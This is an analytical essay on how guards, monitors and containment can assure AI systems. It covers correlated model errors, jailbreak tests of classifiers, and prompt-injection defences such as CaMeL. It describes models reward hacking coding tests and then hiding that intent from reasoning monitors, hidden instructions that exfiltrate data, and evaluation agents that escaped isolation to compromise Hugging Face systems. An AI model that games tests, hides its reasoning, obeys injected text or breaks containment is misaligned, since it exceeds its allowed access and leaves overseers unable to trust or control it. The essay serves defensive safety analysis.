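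The accident was only partly the failure of an opaque network, though. The designers chose to discard the tracking record, a decision Uber later reversed. They also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which is a failure of hazard analysis. When the software finally recognised an emergency, a rule meant to prevent false alarms suppressed braking for one second. Engineers could have found all three faults by established methods. Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers now combine sensor data in better ways, but that nobody knows how to assure the results.

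The car also had a factory-fitted emergency brake, made by Volvo, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. One reason was that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the brake's performance, but it suggests how much a guard can gain from perceiving the road independently. Such a guard is still not necessarily assured, since some emergency brakes use machine learning too.

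Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest that the car use its existing picture to predict what the sensors should report next, and correct the picture when the prediction is wrong. Most perception systems instead start from the sensor data and work up to a list of objects. If a vehicle the car has been tracking suddenly vanishes, a slower process might infer that an undetected truck is hiding it, and the car could change lanes as a precaution. This design keeps the history that Uber's software discarded. Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence in the design, because its parts would still learn from examples.

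### Guardrails inside a language model

A language model uses a single network to interpret the situation and choose the response. Developers usually protect it with guardrails, which they train into the model or build onto it. Suppose a company's agent pays invoices, and its developer has trained it not to pay fraudulent ones. If the model mistakes a forged invoice for a genuine one, the guardrail won't trigger, and the agent will pay it. The Uber case had the same problem, but here the rule and the misreading are inside the same network.

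Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guardrails can help, but say nobody can assure how much. They find it hard to argue that a guardrail is independent of the model it belongs to. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, can unintentionally weaken a model's protections. They worry that as models improve, application developers will trust them more and remove external checks, which could make the applications less dependable. They offer no measurements of this effect.

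The alternative is an external AI checker, a second model that takes the request and the proposed action as input and makes its own assessment. Bloomfield and Rushby call this arrangement "weakly assured". Weak assurance is enough for the middle layer in their designs for cars because the emergency brake backs it up. Many language-model applications have no equivalent to the brake, so the safety claim has to rest on the checker. An AI checker is certain to be imperfect, so its probability of imperfection is 1 and the bound for assured guards is no better than the main model's own failure rate.

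### General rules without a context

Another idea is to have the guard enforce general principles, such as honesty, fairness and respect for privacy. Anthropic has trained its Claude models on a written list of such principles, which it calls a constitution. Bloomfield and Rushby would want an assured external guard to enforce a list like this, but they doubt anyone can build one, because applying a principle requires knowledge of the situation. For example, if loan applications don't mention race, a guard against racial bias would have to infer each applicant's race, probably with another learned component.

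Ethical rules have the same difficulty, and people also disagree about which rule should prevail. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car that can either hit a vehicle that has run a red light or swerve onto the sidewalk. One principle would minimise injuries, another would protect the car's passengers, and a third would spare the pedestrians because they never accepted the risks of car travel. Even if everyone agreed on the principle, the guard would still have to detect how many people were on the sidewalk.

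A specific application can supply some of the missing context. Khanmigo, a teaching assistant that Khan Academy built on a language model, has mechanisms to detect plagiarism and other abuses because its designers know that its users are students. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore like application builders to develop more specific controls from general rules, although they expect the assurance to remain weak.

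Some outputs can be checked without a representation of the world. In autoformalization, a language model translates requirements from ordinary English into a formal language, and a conventional verification tool checks the translation for errors. The model revises its translation until the tool accepts it. Engineers can assure the tool, so it doesn't matter how the model produced the text. But the tool cannot detect when a consistent translation differs from what the customer wanted. A person or another model has to catch that error.

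### Do different models make different mistakes?

If no single checker is good enough, developers can add one from a different company and hope that it fails on different cases. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this hope for conventional software in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs. The programs were good, and six of them never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, only about a tenth as many inputs would have caused shared failures.

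The experiment refuted the assumption of independence, but most failures still affected only a minority of the programs, so a vote among several programs could correct them. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable. They object that nobody can show how much diversity helps in a particular case, because showing that two good components fail independently would take as much testing as showing a very low failure rate.

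Language models have more in common than the students' programs did, because their developers use similar methods and train on much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one data set, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second data set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

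Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when from different companies. Goel and colleagues likewise found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Changing supplier may not help much. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found that small models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than those from different families.

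These percentages apply only when both models are wrong. A safety calculation also needs the chance of that happening. The percentages are still relevant when a checker works out its own answer and compares, because it will approve a wrong answer that matches its own. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

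Two other papers measured how often models fail on the same questions. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 practical calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between their results, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they fail on exactly the same problems. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of one model each formed beliefs about a teammate. A single copy of Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time, and all three were wrong together 9% of the time, compared with about 0.15% if their errors had been independent. The three copies provided only as much information as 1.11 independent observers. For GPT-5.4-mini, a weaker model, the rates were 32% for a single copy and 16% for all three. The better model reduced individual errors by two thirds but shared errors by less than half. Mixing different models removed some of the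 overlap, but all of them still had difficulty with the hard cases.

### What a shared error does to the arithmetic

A simple model from *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) shows why a moderate correlation matters so much. Suppose that the main model and the checker each misjudge a fraction p of cases. With probability ρ they succeed or fail together, and otherwise they act independently. Then:

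probability that both fail = ρp + (1 − ρ)p²

If p is one in 100 and ρ is 0.4, the first term is 0.004 and the second is 0.00006, so nearly all joint failures come from shared errors. The total is about one in 250. If the errors were independent, it would be one in 10,000.

| Correlation ρ | Both fail, if each fails once in 100 | Both fail, if each fails once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
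| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 920 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.65 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 1,500 |

A correlation of only 0.01 doubles the joint failure rate in the middle column, and the effect is larger for more reliable components. At a correlation of 0.4, making both models ten times more reliable makes the pair only about ten times more reliable, whereas a pair of independent models would become a hundred times more reliable. The checker still stops roughly 60% of the main model's errors, but that isn't enough to make a very reliable pair out of two modestly reliable models.

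Adding more models has a similar limit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A guard could instead stop the system whenever any model disagreed. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so this rule would let through wrong answers on at most 1.6% of them. It would also stop many correct answers, which someone would have to review.

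No such alarm can detect an error that every model shares, because a shared error produces no disagreement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) states this point mathematically for panels of AI judges. Without further assumptions, the judges' scores alone are not enough to identify an error they all share. To estimate that error, a developer needs correct answers from another source, such as human experts or a physical measurement.

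Most of this evidence concerns honest mistakes on questions with known answers, and a guard's job may be different. If the main model misbehaves because of a flaw in its training, a checker from another company may lack that flaw and may easily recognise the misconduct. The correlation could then be much lower than 0.4. It could also be higher during an attack, since an attacker can search for inputs that fool both models. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work on image recognition in which researchers found patterns that disrupt any classifier. A developer who relies on diversity therefore needs to measure how often the actual pair of models fail together on the kind of case the guard is meant to stop.

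### What can the best AI guards do?

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented AI guards. In the first version, described in January 2025, one classifier examines what the user sends, another examines the answer as the model produces it, and either can stop the exchange. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such content is a favourable case for a guard because the classifier needs little context to judge it.

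Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions in detail. None of the 183 active participants found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power, so Anthropic built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 artificial attacks. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing power use by 23.7%.

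In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system for a week. After participants had spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total, four of them had passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Under the formula for clean test runs, 3,000 hours without a failure would give only even odds of another 3,000 without one, so this outcome is unsurprising. The comparison is loose because the two tests involved different versions of the system and different attackers.

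The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, followed in January 2026. A first stage that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive second stage, which checks the question and answer together. The system also uses probes, small classifiers that take the main model's internal activity as input. It uses about one fortieth as much compute as a baseline that applied the full classifier to every exchange, and it refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

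These results support two kinds of claim. The test with artificial attacks gives a failure rate for the first version's classifiers, which missed about one in 20 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That is a large improvement but still far from the one in 1,000 that Bloomfield and Rushby associate with weak assurance, and it applies only to attacks like those in the test. The human attacks show how much effort it took to break the system. The successor's testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, but this is not a failure rate, because an attacker who finds a method that works will use it every time.

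A claim about how much effort an attack takes is still useful. If a successful attack takes experts hundreds of hours, many people will give up, and the developer has time to notice the others and respond. People make similar claims about locks and safes, and such a claim stops being true when someone publishes a better method. It also cannot show that a harm will occur less than once in a million requests.

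### Reading the model's own reasoning

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they act, and a second model can check it for misconduct. Such a monitor can catch a plan before the model carries it out, or reveal a bad motive behind an action that looks harmless. A March 2025 OpenAI paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describes a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of the systematic cheating, while one that was given only the actions caught 60%. The monitor was weaker than the model it watched, so in this case the guard did not need to match the main system's ability.

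The weakness is that the main model produces the evidence the guard relies on. Nuclear engineers would not let a reactor's shutdown system depend on pressure readings supplied by the control system it is meant to override. The main model's written reasoning may also leave out what influenced its answer. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used them.

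Training can make the omission worse. When Baker and colleagues penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it went on cheating but stopped writing the intention down. They advised developers not to train strongly against what a monitor finds in the reasoning. This restricts how developers can use the monitor, because the most obvious response to bad reasoning is to train it away, and doing so can hide later cases from the monitor.

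The probes in Anthropic's newer classifiers involve a similar compromise. A guard that reads the main model's reasoning or internal activity has information that the final answer may not contain, but it depends more on the model it is checking. An external classifier that sees only the conversation is more independent but has less information. Using both is sensible, provided that the safety argument does not rely on their being independent of each other.

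In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning, had fallen. A conventional guard's failure rate does not change when the main system is updated, as long as the guard keeps its own sensors and the hazards stay the same. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can get worse without anyone changing it, because the next model may write down less of its reasoning or write it less clearly. Developers therefore have to retest the monitor on every new model, using cases where they already know that the model misbehaved.

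## Can a language-model agent be contained in practice?

A monitor that has to judge whether a model is misbehaving will sometimes be wrong. Restricted authority, meaning limits enforced outside the model on which data, tools and actions it can reach, makes some of these judgments unnecessary. If an agent cannot open the payroll file, nobody has to decide whether it has a good reason to open it. A language-model agent is harder to restrict than a geofenced drone because people want it to read whatever it receives and act on it.

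### One email and a folder of files

Suppose Alice runs a small company and asks an assistant to answer the latest email from a customer, who wants to know when an order will arrive. The delivery dates are in a folder of order files. In the simplest design, a single language model receives Alice's request, the text of the email, and tools for opening files and sending messages. The model chooses each step as it goes.

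The email's author could hide an instruction in it, in white text on a white background, to attach the payroll file to the assistant's reply. The model receives Alice's request and the email as one stream of text, and it may follow instructions in both. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Developers can train models to resist it or mark untrusted text so that models treat it differently, but these defences have often failed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting their methods.

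Alice can start by giving the assistant only the access it needs, which is one email, one folder and the ability to send one reply. Ordinary code can grant exactly that. Security engineers call this least privilege. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should treat the model as an operating system treats an unknown program, and enforce every security rule outside the model. At least six of the eleven attacks on real agents that the paper analyses involved excessive privileges. In one, the coding agent Claude Code needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one such command. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent use that command to leak a programmer's secret keys.

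Least privilege protects the payroll file by denying the assistant access to it. But the assistant still needs to read the order folder, which also contains other customers' orders, and to send messages, so it could still send those orders to the wrong person.

### Fixing the plan before anyone reads the email

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs based on the rule that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has taken it in. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each design limits what the agent can do.

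In the strictest design, the action selector, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the results. This design suits a helpline that sends people to the right settings page, but it could not answer Alice's customer. In a looser design, plan-then-execute, the model writes a list of steps from Alice's request alone. The steps might be to read the email, look up the order and reply to the customer. Text in the email cannot add a step to the list, but it can still influence which order the assistant looks up and what the reply contains.

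A third design divides the work between two models, an idea from the programmer Simon Willison. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed this idea into a system called CaMeL, which they described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a short computer program. For Alice's request, it might look like this:

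```
email  = read_latest_email(customer)
number = quarantined_model("Which order does this ask about?", email)
order  = read_order(number)
reply  = quarantined_model("State the delivery date politely", order)
send_email(to=customer, body=reply)
```

The customer's address comes from Alice's address book. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It labels every value with where it came from and who may receive it. Before the program uses a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

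The system can prevent a leak even when the hidden text manipulates the quarantined model. Suppose the text causes the model to return another customer's order number. The program then opens the wrong order, and the quarantined model writes a reply from it. But that order's label allows only the other customer to receive its contents, and the reply inherits the label, so the interpreter blocks it. If the quarantined model returns the name of the payroll file instead, the order tool can reject it because it isn't an order number.

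| Design | What a hidden instruction could still achieve |
|---|---|
| One model with every tool | Anything the tools allow, including sending out the payroll file |
| One model with access only to the order folder | Sending any customer's order to anyone |
| A plan fixed in advance | Changing which order the assistant reads and what it writes |
| A program with labels and policies | Changing the reply, within what this customer is allowed to receive |
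| The same, with Alice approving each reply | Whatever Alice overlooks |

The fourth row can matter more than it does in this small program. Here, the second call to the quarantined model does not include the email, so hidden text can affect the reply only by changing the order number. If Alice had asked for a reply to everything the customer raised, the quarantined model would need the email while writing, and the hidden text could then influence every sentence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) likewise says that an attacker can manipulate an isolated model into returning a wrong summary, even though that model cannot choose which action the agent takes.

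Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a manipulated reply could also hide private information in invisible characters or carry instructions aimed at the recipient's own assistant. Asking Alice to approve each message helps, but she would not notice the invisible characters, and she would find it hard to review a message through a voice interface.

### What can be proved about the design?

A proof of security needs a definition of security that a useful assistant can meet. The traditional definition, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider receives depends on the user's private data. Alice's assistant violates noninterference every time it tells a customer a delivery date, because the date depends on her private data.

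Dongol instead proposes comparing the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same restrictions, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if the reference agent also leaks everything the real agent leaks. More exactly, if an attacker can use an injection to tell two possible values of the private data apart, then some input to the reference agent must also let the attacker tell them apart. If the real agent reveals a delivery date, that is not a new leak, because a customer can learn the date from the reference agent by asking. Revealing a salary is a new leak, because the reference agent never reveals one, whatever the email contains.

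With this definition, Dongol proves a theorem about removing tools. If the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, then every plan is relatively secure. If the agent instead reads the email and opens a private file before giving up its ability to send messages, an injected instruction can exploit the delay. Software checked the proof, which is part of a development of about 31,600 lines that also settles the security of 25 small example agents.

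Alice cannot apply the theorem directly, because her assistant has to send its reply after it reads the email. She could approve the sending instead, but Dongol shows that the kind of approval matters. If her approval allows the next message, whatever it says, an injected message can use it up before the real reply goes out. If she approves the exact text and recipient, only that message can leave. An injected attempt to send private data then gets through only if the data happen to match the approved reply, but the match makes the reply arrive one step early, so an attacker who can time the messages might still learn something.

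This sort of evidence can justify high confidence in a guard, since it covers every email that an attacker might write. But it depends on assumptions about the surrounding software, which Dongol lists. For example, every tool call must pass through the monitor, a refused request must have no effect that the attacker can see, and outsiders must not be able to write to sources that the plan treats as trusted. A shared calendar that accepts invitations from strangers would violate the last assumption.

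The definition also allows some large leaks. Suppose a task lets an outsider guess a secret and tells them whether the guess was right. An injection that reveals the whole secret still counts as relatively secure, because the outsider could already have told any two possible secrets apart with the right guess. Dongol offers a stricter definition for such cases. The framework covers only leaks, so it would not detect an injection that deletes Alice's files. It also excludes agents whose model chooses every step, like the simplest version of Alice's assistant, because they have no fixed plan to compare against.

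### Faults in the container's own software

CaMeL's guarantees depend on its interpreter, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two ways for secrets to leak. When a program skips one branch of a condition, CaMeL does not relabel the variables that the branch would have changed, so a variable without a secret label can reveal whether a bank balance is above some limit. The second leak is in the code around the interpreter, which reruns a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so someone able to trigger many runs could extract the secret one bit at a time. An email's author does not write the program that CaMeL runs, which should make both leaks harder to exploit, but an assured guard must not have faults of this kind.

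Garby and colleagues built an interpreter that labels every value at every step, and proved in the proof assistant Lean that it enforces the labels. They believe it is the first software for running a language-model agent to have machine-checked security theorems about its own code. Like most such theorems, theirs allow a small leak, because whether a program finishes can reveal a little information.

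Another fault can appear when developers connect several agents that are secure on their own. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents its own CaMeL protection. One agent searched a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked the agents to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address as well. The database agent and the coordinator treated the text as untrusted data and ignored the instruction. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated everything in that request as trusted. The messaging agent's privileged model wrote a program that sent the data to both the colleague and the outside address.

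The researchers' solution gives agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for untrusted values that the receiving agent's planner never sees. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate protection for each agent and 0.0% with the two channels. An attacker who knows about the design flaw in separate protection can target it every time, so the 0.2% rate is a poor measure of that flaw.

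The parts of a system can also be separated in time. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe an assistant that saves the details of an invoice on Monday, including an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay the invoice. The money goes to the wrong account, even though the plan is correct and contains no injected instructions. An assistant with memory therefore has to store the labels along with the data.

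### How many tasks are lost?

Labels block legitimate work as well as attacks. Girrens and Wang measured this effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out 97 tasks involving simulated email, messaging, travel and banking. Their system writes a complete plan and checks it before using any tool. The agent completed 53.0% of the tasks when the plan was fixed in advance but the flow of information was not checked, and 29.0% when it was strictly checked. On a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, strict checks reduced the completion rate from 62.5% to 35.3%.

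Most of the loss came from one rule, which forbids untrusted data from influencing a more trusted action. The checks rejected about 53% of the plans in the first experiment, typically because a plan passed one tool's output to another tool that required trusted input. A rule this strict could also reject Alice's request, because the order number comes from the customer's email. Her developers could add a narrow exception that accepts the number once ordinary code has confirmed that it belongs to one of this customer's orders. Girrens and Wang suggest such exceptions as future work. Someone has to write and justify each one, and a careless exception would again let untrusted data influence a more trusted action.

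In this experiment, adding the strict checks to the fixed plan reduced the number of successful attacks only from four in 949 to none. Judging by these figures alone, Alice might reasonably decide that the checks are not worth losing almost half of the useful work. But the attacks came from a standard set, and real attackers would look for cases that a fixed plan does not cover, such as the changed bank account. Even for attacks like those in the set, the success rate with the checks on could still be as high as about one in 300, at 95% confidence. The analysis of what the checks make impossible is a stronger reason to use them than these results.

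Other results suggest that the loss depends heavily on the design and the model. Girrens and Wang used a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, and gave it only one attempt at writing each plan. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL completed half as many AgentDojo banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off. Their own agent, whose checks are always on, did about as well as CaMeL with its checks off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested their two-channel design with five models and found that the strongest ones completed only modestly fewer tasks with it.

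A system that refuses an agent's action can also offer the agent a safe way to continue. *APPA* (2026) describes one that responds to a failed check by suggesting possible remedies, such as getting a missing approval or using a separate workspace for the untrusted data. It completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and the researchers observed no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. The corresponding author works for a vendor. The tests also used different tasks from the other studies, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

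This approach cannot work for some tasks because the untrusted text has to determine the outcome. If Alice asks an agent to rank job applications, each applicant has written part of the evidence. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls the required property judgment integrity, meaning that the decision should depend on the relevant content of the text and stay the same when someone adds irrelevant manipulation. A label can record that an applicant wrote the text, but it cannot separate an honest claim of experience from a sentence designed to sway the model. Software agents have a related problem because they often need to follow instructions they find while working, such as the manual for an unfamiliar tool. A rule that blocks all new instructions would make them much less useful.

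### Outputs that ordinary software can check

Engineers can restrict what an agent does by limiting its access, and for some tasks they can also check its output with ordinary software. Formal proofs are the clearest example. A proof assistant such as Lean checks each step against a small set of logical rules, so engineers need to assure only the checker, which is far smaller than the model.

Plans are the next best case. A program can confirm that a proposed delivery route visits every customer, keeps each truck below its weight limit and respects the drivers' hours, even if the route was hard to find. SPA's check on a plan's information flow works the same way, because it runs before the agent uses any tool. For code, software can check that a sorting routine returns the same items in the right order. Checking that a payroll system does what the company needs is much harder, because someone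 has to state those needs precisely.

Alice's developers could use this idea to close the gap in the fourth row of the table. They could replace the quarantined model's reply with a fixed sentence that has blanks for the order number and the date, and have ordinary code copy the date from the order file. No hidden instruction could then alter the wording, but the assistant also couldn't explain a delay or answer a question about packaging. The developers can choose how much of the output to make checkable, but each step removes some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive.

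Even the fixed sentence can be wrong, for example if the warehouse has postponed the delivery and nobody has updated the file. The checker receives the same file whether or not the date is still correct. Alglave and Cousot (2026) state this limit precisely in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*. A guard is sound if it accepts an observation only when every state of the world that matches the observation is acceptable. It can accept all the acceptable cases and no others only if its observations always distinguish acceptable states from unacceptable ones. A guard that sees only the order file must reject every reply to be sound. If it accepts replies, it will sometimes let a wrong date through.

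More observations, such as a live feed from the warehouse, can help, but somebody has to know which ones are needed. Alglave and Cousot prove that choosing a small sufficient set is computationally hard in general. They also show how a correct check can become outdated. In their example, an agent checks a draft passport application and records that it is ready before the applicant edits a required field. The record is still true of the old draft, but the agent may treat it as permission to submit the new one. The rules and facts that define a valid application have to come from outside the checking system, which cannot confirm that they are right.

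Bloomfield and Rushby suggest probing an AI by running several copies on slightly different inputs when no exact check exists. For example, a company could change only the applicant's name on a loan application and see whether the answer changes. This can expose bias, but a consistent answer may still be wrong.

### Advice from security agencies

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Programmers could solve SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. The centre warns that prompt injection may never be solved as completely, because language models do not keep the two separate. It recommends conventional safeguards that limit what the system can do, and says that a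 language model may be the wrong choice if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several other countries advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* also advises operators to keep people involved and to build in ways for the AI to fail without disrupting critical operations.

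Both documents support Bloomfield and Rushby's practical advice. Neither gives a method for calculating how reliable a restricted agent is, so an operator who follows them still has to build the assurance case. Industry practice is more mixed. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. They identified four ways in which organisations establish trust in generative AI: containment, operational experience, engineering practice and statistics.

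### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in internal training and evaluation went beyond their intended bounds and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* summarises the incident, citing OpenAI's account. OpenAI had disabled some of the models' usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they communicated, and they also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. They did this while pursuing their evaluation tasks, and no outside attacker directed them.

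This was a failure of the other half of restricted authority, the limits on what a model can reach when the model itself is pursuing something its operators don't want. Unlike in a prompt injection attack, nobody had hidden an instruction in an email, so a design like CaMeL, which protects a trustworthy plan from hostile data, would not have addressed it.

### Was the container poor, or was the agent different?

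On one reading, the incident supports the dependability argument. OpenAI's test environment was a research facility, and no regulator had asked for an assurance case of the kind a reactor's shutdown system needs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that the protections fell short of three long-established principles because they did not check every route to the outside, did not control how information flowed between the agents, and gave the agents more access than the work required. The paper argues that such failures do not show that containment is inherently ineffective.

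This reading explains what happened, but it doesn't show that a better container design would have contained the agents. Engineers can always find an unmet principle after a failure, and the incident includes no container that met every principle and contained the same agents. The paper acknowledges that such a container is difficult to build and validate, particularly when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

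On the second reading, a capable agent differs from the components that safety engineers usually guard because it can look for faults in its container, try a different approach after each refusal and pass on what it finds. A control system that pushes a reactor towards its limits does so by accident and does not learn from being stopped. Suppose each deliberate attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a usable fault. A single agent that makes ten attempts has about a 0.1% chance of finding one. If 1,000 agents each make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, and if the agents can communicate, any that succeeds can tell the rest.

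A container's record with earlier models is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with a stronger one. The same problem arose for guards under attack, where only the probability that the guard is imperfect still limits the risk. Dongol's theorem has a related gap, because it assumes that the model obeys injected instructions on a schedule fixed in advance. It leaves to future work a model that decides when to act by examining a secret or the monitor's responses, as an agent that probes its container does.

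The second reading is right about evidence from ordinary operation, but it overstates how new the problem is. Safety engineers have mostly dealt with accidents, but computer security engineers have always assumed an intelligent opponent. An operating system has to withstand any sequence of requests from a hostile program, even one written by someone who has studied the system's code. If engineers have proved that it does, a cleverer opponent has to attack the proof's assumptions, for example by finding a route that the monitor does not cover. Removing permissions also has a predictable effect, because every action that was blocked before stays blocked if the rules and their enforcement are otherwise unchanged.

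Engineers who plan to contain a capable agent therefore need proofs for the parts of the container that are small enough to prove secure. For the rest, they need tests in which agents at least as capable as that one try to break out. Such tests can miss weaknesses, so a failure to break out doesn't prove that the container is secure, and the results become outdated when the next model arrives.

How much engineers can prove about a container depends on the agent's job. Alice's assistant needs to read one email, look up one order and send one reply. Engineers could describe those operations completely and build a monitor small enough to verify. For a research agent that installs software, runs its own code and works on shared machines, the container includes every service the agent can reach. OpenAI's agents had this second kind of container, as do many of the agents that companies most want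 to use.

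## What does the argument concede about frontier models?

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards and restricted permissions cannot deal with everything a frontier model might do. They concede that some harms involve no failure, that many tasks have no clear standard of correctness, and that a widely used model affects society in ways nobody can list. Their largest concession is that for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, they turn to alignment, which they elsewhere call intractable.

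### Harm from a model that works

A guard on a drone checks for failures, such as flying towards the edge of the permitted airspace. In their 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby write that a general-purpose model can also do harm through "the system's capabilities". In their examples, the model does what the user asks, such as carrying out research that helps someone make a biological weapon, running social network campaigns to influence an election, or searching for security flaws in other people's software.

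Making the model more reliable can increase this kind of harm. Suppose people send a model a million requests to find security flaws, and 1% of the requests come from attackers. If the model succeeds half the time, it fails on 500,000 requests and helps attackers 5,000 times. A model that succeeds 99% of the time fails on only 10,000 requests, but helps attackers 9,900 times. A tester who counts failures would report a fifty-fold improvement, even though attackers get almost twice as much help. Defenders get the same increase, so the effect on security depends partly on who acts on the findings first.

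A developer could define helping an attacker as a failure and build a guard against it, but a request to find a security flaw seldom shows the sender's purpose. The developer can instead check users' identities and reserve the full capability for people with a legitimate need. This restricts the user's authority as well as the model's, though an attacker may still steal an approved account.

Developers say these capabilities already exist. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 safety report on two new models. OpenAI judged that both models met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of its two levels, and its High threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches these thresholds by doing difficult work well, so a low failure rate offers no reassurance about these capabilities.

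### No standard of correctness and no clear boundary

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that for models used as office agents, the only available standard may be "I know it when I see it". This is a problem for the arithmetic of assured guards, because both numbers in the bound refer to stated safety properties, and neither has a clear meaning if nobody can state those properties.

Engineers can still state narrow prohibitions, such as that an assistant must never send the payroll file outside the company. The bound applies to that prohibition, but not to a claim that the assistant's advice is sound.

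A general-purpose chatbot also has no setting smaller than society as a whole. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby warn against drawing the system boundary around the algorithm alone. They would include members of the public who find unexpected uses for the model, and the infrastructure that distributes its updates. They mention the CrowdStrike crash of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world. But if the boundary includes everyone a chatbot might affect, hazard analysts have no natural place to stop.

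Even a complete list of component failures would miss some accidents. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow described "normal accidents", which he expected in systems that combine interactive complexity (parts affect one another in ways nobody anticipates) with tight coupling (the effects spread before anyone can intervene). *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) stresses that these accidents can happen when no component has failed, and argues that people routinely overlook this in AI systems.

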